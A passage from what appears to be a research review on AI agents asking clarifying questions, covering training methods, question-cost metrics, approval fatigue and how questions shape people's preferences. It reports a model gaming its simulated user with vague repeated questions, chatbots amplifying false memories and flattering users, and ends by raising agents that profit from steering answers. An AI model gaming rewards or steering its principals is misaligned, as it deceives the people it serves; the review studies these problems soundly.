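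The reward depends on whether the question has a fault, such as repeating an earlier question, drifting off the subject or merely restating the request:

R = 2 × relevance + format, if the question has no such fault

R = −2 × penalty + format, if it does

Relevance measures how close the question is in meaning to something the user wants and hasn't yet said. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. A single question with a relevance of 0.7 earns 2.4. The penalty for repeated questions grows each time, with the first earning −3 and the second −7.

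To create training data, the researchers removed some of the details from 50 research requests. They also used the criteria for grading the reports to work out what else a user might want. They arranged the missing information in a graph, so that some questions come up only after the user has answered others. Different routes through this graph produced 371 interviews with 2,347 question-and-answer turns.

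Training has two stages, both using GRPO. In the first, the model practises choosing the next question in these prepared interviews. The researchers then let it question a simulated user, add the resulting conversations to the data, and train again from the original Qwen2.5-7B model, this time with the penalties.

The table compares IntentRL with two other methods that make models ask, CollabLLM and Learn-to-Ask, and with the questions built into two commercial research agents:

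| Who asks the questions | Questions that matched an intent | Intents found | Report score, Qwen's agent | Report score, OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 39.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen's own agent | 9.3% | 6.0% | 40.7 | – |
| OpenAI's own agent | 11.3% | 7.0% | – | 40.3 |
| CollabLLM | 18.0% | 12.7% | 41.9 | 40.1 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 21.1% | 18.5% | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| IntentRL | 36.4% | 27.5% | 43.7 | 44.9 |

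IntentRL did best, but it still missed nearly three quarters of what the users wanted. The test may also favour it, because the tasks, though new to the model, came from the same collection as its training tasks, and the criteria used to grade the reports had also shaped its questions. Its reports scored 1.8 to 4.7 points higher than CollabLLM's across four research agents. On a second collection, Rigorous Bench, its quality scores ranged from 0.4 points higher than CollabLLM's to 0.2 points lower.

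More questions helped only up to a point. Increasing the turns from three to nine raised the share of intents found from 14.2% to 27.5%. With twelve turns, the share hardly rose further, and the reports got worse.

### Habits that suit only the simulator

A model can earn a high reward by exploiting its simulated user's behavior. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used a simulated user that revealed more of its goal in response to any vague question. The model learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. The researchers then told the simulated user to answer such questions with "No, that's all", so that only specific questions earned a reward.

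Training with a predictable simulated user causes a similar problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little to one trained with a more varied user. The first agent earned higher rewards in training but did worse when other models played the user. STaR-GATE's win rate also fell when other models replaced the simulated user from training. It dropped from 72% to 65% with one model and to 62% with another.

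Tests on prepared conversations can miss these habits. When Luo and colleagues removed the penalties from IntentRL, its score on prepared interviews stayed the same. But in live conversations it repeated itself and went off topic, and the share of its questions that matched an intent fell from 36.4% to 12.7%.

Training with less helpful users seems an obvious remedy, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found that it didn't work with GRPO. They hid each sentence of a simulated user's replies from the agent with a probability of 40%. The user didn't know which sentences had gone missing. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B completed in customer service (τ²-bench) and booking (ToolWOZ):

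| Replies in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% hidden | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

The agent trained on full replies scored 11 to 13 points lower when sentences in the replies were hidden. Neither training with hidden sentences nor a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete recovered that loss, although the warning made the agent ask five times as often after a sentence had gone missing. The agent often misjudged what it lacked, and marked about half the details it had received as missing.

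GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so when a task succeeds, it rewards a pointless search as much as a useful question. STAGPO, Bao and colleagues' method, has the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The method then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. With 40% of sentences hidden, this raised success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%, and on τ²-bench from 39.2% to 42.7%. Some of this may be chance, since three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points.

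Hiding random sentences is also a crude imitation of real people, who tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. The results show that agents cope badly with incomplete replies, but not how much their performance would drop with real users.

### Training or calculating at run time

Instead of being trained to ask, an agent can calculate the value of asking a question at each decision, as REVOIR does. A trained model needs less computation in use, because it only has to write the question, while REVOIR has to simulate replies and actions before every decision. But training takes a lot of computation up front. Each round of STaR-GATE takes 125,000 simulated conversations. If each used 1,000 tokens, one round would use as many tokens as REVOIR's extra calculations in roughly 6,000 to 15,000 conversations. Training therefore makes more sense for a product with many users than for an unusual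 task that comes up a few times.

Methods that calculate whether to ask adapt more easily to new circumstances than trained models do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the penalty for asking a question, and REVOIR adjusts immediately to a new value. Most trained models have learned one balance between asking and acting, and must be retrained to change it. REVOIR also did better with unfamiliar users than a model fine-tuned to ask questions. Trained models can transfer too, as Deng and colleagues' retail model did to airline bookings.

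Both approaches depend on simulated users. If the simulation is wrong about how people reply, designers can correct REVOIR's predictions without retraining anything, but a model trained to ask questions may repeat the mistake with every user until they retrain it.

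## What questions cost the people who answer them

To limit its questions sensibly, an agent needs to know how much trouble each one causes. Most methods so far apply a fixed penalty per question or count words, and their designers chose these numbers without measuring how much questions bother people.

To answer an agent's question, the principal has to stop what they are doing, read the question, understand what the agent needs, work out an answer, and then return to their work. Answering takes a moment if they already know, for example, which team they meant, but much longer if they have to decide something new. They may also be annoyed if the agent could have found the answer in an email they sent that morning.

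### Scoring a question

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues combine these parts into a single user-attention cost:

cost of a conversation = sum over all questions of [1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)]

The 1 stands for the interruption. The readability score r, from 0 to 20, reflects how easy the question is to understand and answer. The value score v, from 0 to 10, reflects how much the question was worth asking. A language model judge assigns both scores without seeing the reply. A question gets a high value score only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, the conversation doesn't already contain it, and the agent can't look it up. Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units.

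Suppose an agent asks two questions about the report, and the judge scores them like this:

| Part of the cost | "Should this go to the core team or the whole department?" | "Prior to distribution, kindly confirm the document's file format and storage location." |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 1 | 1 |
| Reading effort | 0.1 (r = 18) | 0.4 (r = 12) |
| Avoidability | 0.1 (v = 9) | 0.9 (v = 1) |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.3 |

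The second question is almost twice as burdensome, mainly because the agent can see the file for itself. The formula ignores timing, so it treats an interruption as equally burdensome whether the principal is idle or in a meeting. Horvitz's rule can treat it as more burdensome when the user is concentrating.

### Limits of one to three questions

Zhang and colleagues tested interruption budgets, which cap the number of messages in which an agent may ask the user something. Once the agent reaches the cap, the system rejects further questions and prompts the agent to proceed with the information it has. Identity checks and confirmations that company policy requires don't count toward the cap.

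The researchers ran eight models, from Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 to Grok-4.6 and GPT-6-Astra, on 382 tasks in retail support, airline bookings, telecom support and online shopping. Simulated users began with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked. The rewards below are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Limit on questions | Reward | Attention cost saved | Share of the gain from asking kept |
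|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 35.4 | 100% | 0% |
| One | 42.3 | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 45.4 | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 46.6 | 36% | 80% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 0% | 100% |

Agents that asked no questions earned 72% of the reward that agents earned with no limit on questions. Agents limited to one question earned 86%, which is only half of the gain from unlimited questions, and agents limited to three earned 94%.

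Questions that agents asked after the first three earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost, about half the average. A limit of three therefore benefits only users who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of cost.

The right limit on questions also depends on the task. In online shopping, agents limited to one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can give several requirements in one reply. In the other three areas, they kept only 20% to 35%.

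Softer methods did little to reduce the burden. An instruction to ask sparingly lowered it by 16%, while the researchers' adaptation of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method raised it by 4%. When the researchers gave three GPT models both this method and a limit, the models asked less valuable questions than with the limit alone and earned 4.6 fewer points for the same burden. This is weak evidence against the value-of-information rule itself, because the adaptation measured how much an answer would raise the agent's confidence rather than how much it would improve the result.

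A limit also leaves the required exchanges in place. With a limit, these averaged about 3.7 per conversation, more than the 2.8 optional questions that agents asked without one. If each required exchange also counts as one unit of burden, the reduction in burden falls to between 17% and 38%.

### Do people agree with the score?

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their scores. In half the pairs, the two agents had asked questions equally often. In 75% of their answers about those pairs, excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring.

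Avoidable questions seem to explain most of this. The value score alone predicted the annotators' choices 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the number of words in the questions. But the conversations in each pair differed little in reading effort, so the comparison couldn't show much about its effect. When one agent asked more often than the other, the annotators found its conversation more tiring in only 62.5% of answers.

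The annotators read these conversations afterwards and didn't answer any of the questions themselves. Their judgements support the ranking of conversations, but don't show that an avoidable question burdens people twice as much as a necessary one.

### Checking questions against a memory

Zhang and colleagues added a review step because a limit on questions doesn't determine which ones an agent should ask. Before a question reaches the user, a second call to the same model checks it against a memory of the user's earlier replies and the facts the agent has found. It then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

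At the same limit, memory-guided review cut the attention cost by another 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. With a second judge from another model family, the improvement in value was smaller and could be due to chance, though this judge also agreed with human annotators less often.

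Without the memory, the reviewer blocked good and bad questions alike, and agents earned less reward for the same cost. When GPT-6-Astra handled telecom problems, the memory reduced repeated questions about the customer's phone line from 36% to 1%.

In online shopping, the reviewer blocked too many questions. It treated the options on a product page, such as the waist sizes in stock, as if they were the shopper's preferences. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked concerned requirements the shopper hadn't mentioned. The researchers then required the reviewer to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the user. On three models, this raised the average reward from 40.0 to 45.2.

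Asking too little was the larger problem in shopping anyway. Even without a limit, agents learned only 31% of what the shoppers wanted.

The benefit of review also depended on how forthcoming the simulated users were. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Astra and a limit of one question, review raised the reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed their original instructions.

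### Some models deserve more questions

The models differed greatly in how much they gained from the user's attention. The last column gives the best limit for a user who would trade three points of reward to avoid one unit of cost:

| Model | Reward gained by asking without a limit | Attention cost | Gain per unit | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 23.0 | 2.95 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 29.7 | 4.08 | 7.3 | 2 |
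| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 4.49 | 3.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 4.29 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.5 | 7.75 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.5 | 3.31 | 0.8 | 1 |

Models that asked more questions didn't necessarily gain more from them. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Models that were better at the task didn't necessarily ask better questions either. Grok-4.3 earned the second-highest reward without asking but ranked sixth in gain per unit.

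### Good and poor questions with real users

Studies with real people show how much the quality of a question matters. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, had 89 people search the web for information on topics such as the city of Bellevue in Washington. Some saw clarifying questions above the results. A good one asked which Bellevue they meant and offered five choices. A poor one assumed that they meant a hospital in New York. The researchers wrote the questions in advance and compared sessions with questions of only one quality:

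| Questions shown | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | Relevant results found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.7 |
| Only poor | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| Only medium | 3.63 | 1.7 |
| Only good | 3.65 | 2.0 |

Poor questions lowered satisfaction about as much as good ones raised it. Ratings varied widely between people, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance. When the search engine showed a question after every search, whatever its quality, people found only 1.2 to 1.4 relevant results per minute.

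A good question did little to make up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one, and 2.97 in sessions where another poor question followed.

People could also ignore these questions, and they clicked an answer to only about a quarter of the poor ones. An agent that stops work until it gets a reply doesn't give its principal that choice, so a poor question from an agent may do more harm.

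*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier search study, also found that good questions improved both performance and satisfaction. But it found medium-quality questions harmful, and concluded that people may be better off with no question than with a medium-quality or poor one. The two studies disagree about medium-quality questions, though neither supports asking every question the system can think of.

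An AI assistant's clarifying questions can improve the user's experience more than they improve the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the response. But they rated its usefulness at 5.6 on average, compared with 5.4 among people who weren't asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Higher satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a question helped the agent do the task.

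### How many questions, and when

People will answer quite a few questions if each one brings them closer to what they want. In an online experiment, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that people looking for a product were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, but not many more. Most kept answering until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. People who delegate a task to an agent would probably stop sooner, because they want to save time.

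Between 12% and 17% of the answers in that experiment contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. Errors this common can make a question nearly worthless. In the earlier example with the salary figures, a 15% error rate would cut the value of asking from 2.8 to about 0.1 when the agent leans towards the department. People probably make fewer mistakes about which team they meant than about the details of a product, but a tired or hurried principal will make more of them.

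The number of questions people can manage depends on the kind of question. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways to learn what people want from an assistive robot. Participants who made repeated comparisons completed only about 41 in 30 minutes and became severely fatigued. The paper's method, which uses feedback in ordinary language, took just over six minutes and felt much less demanding. The comparisons used in methods such as OPEN can therefore be informative but exhausting.

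Answering an interviewer's questions can take longer than filling in a form without being more tiring. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described what they wanted from a feed either to an AI interviewer or in a structured written form. The interview took longer but required similar mental effort, and people felt less frustrated and less rushed. Some people using the form struggled to think of what to write.

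People disagree about the best moment to ask. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a system for teaching household robots asked people about their belongings during or after tidying. One participant enjoyed chatting while working and found questions afterwards more disruptive. Another had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about an earlier one. Others preferred to answer once they had finished, and one wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. An agent should probably let its principal choose when to answer.

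### Wording, batching and options

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches benefit most from clarification. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), users of a coding assistant compared its questions with a baseline's and found the assistant's more precise and focused in 68% of cases. This shows which questions users preferred, but not whether those questions led to better code.

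Putting several questions into one message interrupts people less often, but some of the questions can go unanswered. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice system built on GPT-4o interview 15 people. The system was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns in which it asked something contained several questions. People often answered only the first. Speech probably makes this worse, because listeners can't look back at a question they have forgotten.

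Limits on the number of messages also encourage agents to batch their questions. In the tests of interruption budgets, the share of messages containing more than one question rose from 53% with no limit to 64% when agents could send only one message. The one-message limit still reduced the total number of questions by 68%, so the agents weren't simply packing all their questions into one message. Batching makes most sense when the principal can answer everything at once, such as questions about the size, colour and price of a shirt, and works less well when the second question depends on the answer to the first.

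Offering options makes a question quicker to answer, as long as they include the right one. The good question about Bellevue listed five places, including the city in Washington. A medium-quality question asked only whether the person meant Bellevue in Nebraska. For the report, the agent could offer "core team", "whole department" and "someone else", so a principal who meant the client's team wouldn't have to choose a wrong answer.

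### When people approve without reading

Agents also interrupt people to ask for permission, with the added danger that people who see too many requests may start to approve them without reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

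Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's own product, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

A controlled test with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Still, one would expect this decline if people stop reading the prompts as a session goes on.

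An agent that learns from approvals should therefore give them little weight. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its principal wants an action. If the principal approves every wanted action but also 86% of unwanted ones, about the rate at which the testers approved dangerous commands, then by Bayes' rule an approval raises the agent's confidence only to about 91%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

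Some people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a prompt for permission to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

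Fewer, more informative prompts might keep people's attention. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though plans may also contain more to object to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. It also cites an 84% drop in Claude Code's prompts when the agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act without asking.

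All of these figures concern requests for permission, and people may treat clarifying questions differently. A principal can click "yes" out of habit when asked "I'll send this to the core team, all right?", but has to pick an answer to "Core team or department?" An agent that is unsure of the recipients should therefore ask the second question.

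## How being asked changes what people want and accept

The methods described so far treat an answer as evidence of an intent that existed before the question. This is a safe assumption for a question like "Core team or department?", since the principal probably had one of them in mind when typing the request. But a principal asked whether a report should sound formal or conversational may never have thought about it, and may form a preference while answering. The wording of the question, the options it offers and the conversation before it can then influence the answer.

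Being asked may also make people check the agent's finished work less carefully, even if their answers were accurate.

### Preferences formed while answering

Psychologists call a preference that someone forms in the course of answering a constructed preference. A classic demonstration comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets, such as these:

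| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined that they owned each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

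Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people asked to name a price start from the amount they could win, then adjust it down too little. A $16 prize therefore leads to a high price. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more. Students felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about their other choices, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

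The effect also appeared with real money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), 44 people played a similar game in a Las Vegas casino. They chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the riskier one.

This is a problem for the Bayesian interviewers described earlier, which allow for random mistakes. Asking more questions tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not a bias that comes from the type of question. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times but had priced the riskier bet higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 each time for the safer one. An agent that asked only for choices would have become confident that this student preferred the safer bet, and one that asked only for prices would have become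 confident of the opposite.

The same doubt applies to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators give ratings without an opinion, and others form one on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. So the inconsistent ratings didn't cancel out, though the people who gave them may also have held different views from the rest.

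Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all preferences are constructed. They list signs of a genuine one: it stays the same over time and however the question is worded, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. A principal's choice of who should see salary figures would probably show these signs, while their choice between two shades of blue for a chart might not.

### How wording and framing affect answers

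In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the assumptions of the algorithm learning from them. An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons relies on an assumption about how they choose, such as that they prefer the option that earned the most reward, or the one that shows the best decisions. These criteria can favor different options. Winning the lottery is better than losing it, for example, but buying the ticket may still have been a mistake.

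Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then compared pairs of routes. The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw one of these questions instead:

| Question | What the researchers wanted people to judge | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points earned along the route | Small shift as intended, statistically significant |
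| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | How close the moves were to the best possible | Slight shift as intended, not significant |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points earned and the position reached | No significant shift as intended, but a significant one towards judging the decisions |

The third question comes from a version of the game in which tunnels moved the vehicle to random places. The responses to it suggest that designers can't always predict what a new wording will do. The evidence is tentative, because only nine or ten people answered each version and the statistical tests treated each person's many comparisons separately. Showing people the relevant scores, or training them to calculate those scores, had much clearer effects in the same game. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the results concern how people expressed a preference rather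 than what they wanted.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested 1,648 people with a chatbot that presented the same choice in different ways. In the framing tests, the chatbot described the options differently or added a message in favour of one. For example, it gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. In the status quo tests, the chatbot presented the options neutrally or described one as the current arrangement, such as the university where the person already worked.

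Before each choice, the chatbot interviewed the participant about their preferences on another subject. Some people answered easy questions, such as "Do you like listening to pop music?" Others compared artists whose fees and numbers of shows the chatbot gave only relative to one another. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages. If an option's support starts at 50%, an h of 0.21 is a rise to about 60%, and an h of 0.73 is a rise to about 83%. A dagger marks statistically significant effects.

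| Choice | What changed | After easy questions | After demanding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky plans | Framing | 0.21 | 0.73† |
| Car or public transport | Framing | 0.23 | 0.57† |
| Restaurants | Framing | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Dividing a budget | Status quo | 0.78† | 0.79† |
| University jobs | Status quo | 0.46† | 0.58† |
| Investments | Status quo | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing. The framing groups had only about 45 people each, so this increase is less certain than the strong effects that followed the demanding questions. If the increase is real, an agent that saves its most important question for the end of a tiring interview will get the answer that depends most on how the question was worded.

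The status quo effects were large in two of the three choices, whichever interview came first. An agent that asks "Shall I keep sending this to the core team, or change to the department?" may therefore push its principal towards the core team without meaning to. It can be useful to tell the principal what was done before, but the agent should present an option as the existing practice only if it is.

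A false assumption in a question can change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), witnesses answered misleading questions from a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script or a chatbot that ran on a language model. The rate of false memories was 21.6% with the survey, 26.8% with the scripted chatbot and 36.4% with the language model. The language model could also confirm wrong answers, which may have strengthened the effect. The researchers made the questions misleading on purpose and studied memories rather than preferences. But an agent could mislead its principal by accident if it misread its records and asked, "You left finance out last time. Should I do that again?"

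Chatbots can also change opinions by arguing for one side. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), some chatbots tried to raise or lower people's support for defence spending. Support rose by 0.18 points on average among people who talked to a chatbot in favour of more spending, and fell by 0.25 among those who talked to a neutral one. Their views on other spending, such as schools, did not change significantly. This is persuasion, so we can learn little from it about an agent that asks a question without taking a side.

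### Whether interviews change preferences

Li and colleagues tested whether GATE's interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, such as whether to read a particular article, they compared the share of interviewed participants who said yes with the share among participants who had written a description instead. The shares were similar, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not changed people's preferences.

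However, the comparison could have missed a moderate change. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject, and in a group of 25, chance typically moves a share near 50% by about 10 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions would also cancel out in the averages. People who write down their preferences may construct some of them too, so the comparison group may also have been influenced.

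In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) used a more sensitive design that measured each person's priorities three times. They asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Participants worked on the first dilemma alone. For the second, 150 talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-generated summary of the considerations. Everyone then worked on a third dilemma without AI. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values after each dilemma.

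The chatbots were instructed to help people reason and never to recommend a decision. Even so, participants who talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the group that read the summary, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), a small to medium effect. The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma.

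These were open conversations in which the chatbots could raise considerations that the fixed summary left out, so the result doesn't show that one clarifying question would have the same effect. Rahman and colleagues also didn't measure whether the shift changed which decision people recommended. Both studies may well be right, and a conversation may briefly change people's general priorities without much effect on whether they want to read an article about yoga.

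If an agent with long-term memory records an answer from a ten-minute conversation as a lasting preference, it could keep acting on a priority that the principal held only that afternoon. It could instead store the task and date with the answer, and check with the principal again before relying on it for something important.

Principals may not be able to tell the agent that a conversation influenced them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's ratings of the chatbots didn't predict how much their priorities shifted. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) had a similar result in an experiment where 616 people discussed a controversial topic aloud with GPT-4o. The model flattered or agreed with nearly everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but not how much their opinions changed. Whether someone enjoyed a conversation therefore doesn't show whether it influenced them.

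### People check less after answering questions

*Is That Clear?* reports an experiment in which clarifying questions left people more satisfied. The experiment also tested whether people would notice mistakes in the response that followed the questions.

Each of the 180 participants worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as renting a flat, buying a car or planning a dinner with friends. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of preference. For instance, someone who needed a smart lock had to have it installed within a week, but could install it themselves or have someone else do it.

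Half the participants received a response straight away. The others first answered two questions, each about the preference for one part of the decision. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance, and the program assembled them to match the participants' answers. One of each person's three responses met every requirement. The other two each broke one requirement, for example by recommending a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could see the requirements next to the response and accept it or request changes.

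| Result | No questions | Two questions first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Requests that named the fault, as a share of faulty responses | 38% | 30% | No |
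| Faults people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Responses for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

Trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either. People seem to have concluded that the assistant had this task under control, but not that it was more reliable in general.

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the responses fitted people's preferences better when the assistant had asked about them. The share of responses that led to a request for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19% to 11%. People who answered questions were readier to accept both correct and faulty responses, but they didn't become worse at telling them apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty responses was 24 percentage points for them and 22 points for the others.

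People who answered questions accepted 60% of responses with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part it hadn't asked about. They named the fault in 23% of the first group of responses and 37% of the second. Both differences were significant, but the difference in how many faults people later said they had noticed was not. People who answered no questions accepted 39% of faulty responses, which is close to the 43%, so nearly all the extra acceptance among those who answered questions concerned matters the assistant had raised.

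The researchers suggest that answering a question makes a matter feel settled. Someone who has said they will install the lock themselves sees that the response respects this, and may not go back to check the deadline. People may also look less critically at a recommendation that matches their taste. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant always used the answers it received. People who had already thought about the options may also have needed less time to read the response, though this wouldn't explain why they accepted more faults.

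If people accept 39% of faulty results when they haven't been asked a question and 52% when they have, the questions must prevent at least a quarter of the faults to keep the number accepted from rising (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). A question about taste may prevent none of the faults that concern a deadline or a budget.

Those percentages may not apply to ordinary work, because two thirds of the responses contained a fault and participants didn't have to live with the results. Principals might check more carefully if their own money is at stake, or check less if they're using an agent to save time.

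### How to ask fairly

A fair question presents its options evenly. In *Is That Clear?*, every question offered two options and described a benefit and a drawback of each. An agent could ask about the length of a report in the same way: "A two-page version is quicker to read but leaves out the regional figures. A ten-page version includes them but takes longer. Which would suit you?" It can also vary which option comes first, so that any advantage from being first doesn't always go to the same option.

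The options should usually include "neither", in case the agent has missed what the principal wants, and "no preference", in case there is nothing to find out. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" as an option greatly changed the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people had been choosing an answer only because they had to.

Suppose a quarter of principals firmly want a short report, a quarter firmly want a long one, and half have no settled preference. The agent asks, "Short or long?" Those with a firm preference state it, and 80% of the others choose whichever option comes first. The share who say "short" is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, but only about 38% of them (0.25 ÷ 0.65) firmly want a short report. An agent that assumed everyone had a firm preference would put that figure at 100%.

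If half of the undecided principals chose "no preference" when the agent offered it, the probability would rise to 56%. An answer that goes against the order of the options is also stronger evidence. With the original question, a principal who says "long" has a 71% probability of firmly wanting a long report.

The agent can still write a short report for anyone who says "short", since those who were undecided will probably be happy with it. But it shouldn't assume that they will want short reports from now on. When a lasting preference matters, the agent could ask again later in different words, or check whether the principal makes the same choice in practice. Doing this for every preference would be tiring, and even a consistent answer can mislead if the agent and the principal understand a word differently. One principal may always ask for a "helpful" summary and mean an informative one,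 while another means one that tells them what to do.

Better-worded questions may not make people check the result. The questions in *Is That Clear?* were balanced, and participants rated them 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, yet people accepted more faulty responses after answering them. *Is That Clear?* recommends that an assistant check its own work more carefully in the parts it has asked about, and then prompt the user to compare the result with their requirements, but it didn't test either measure. It also warns that marking a topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to look at it again.

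After asking, the agent should restate the fixed requirements next to what it found. "This lock suits self-installation" confirms only the preference. Adding "but it arrives in two weeks, and you need it installed within one" makes the problem hard to miss. Before sending the salary report, the agent could write, "You chose the core team. Its mailing list has 14 addresses, and two of them are outside the company."

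## When an agent gains by steering the answers

Some agents earn more from one answer than from another. In the earlier example of report length, half the principals had no settled preference and mostly chose whichever option came first. Suppose the agent earns 10 for a short report and 6 for a long one, because people find more to object to in long reports.

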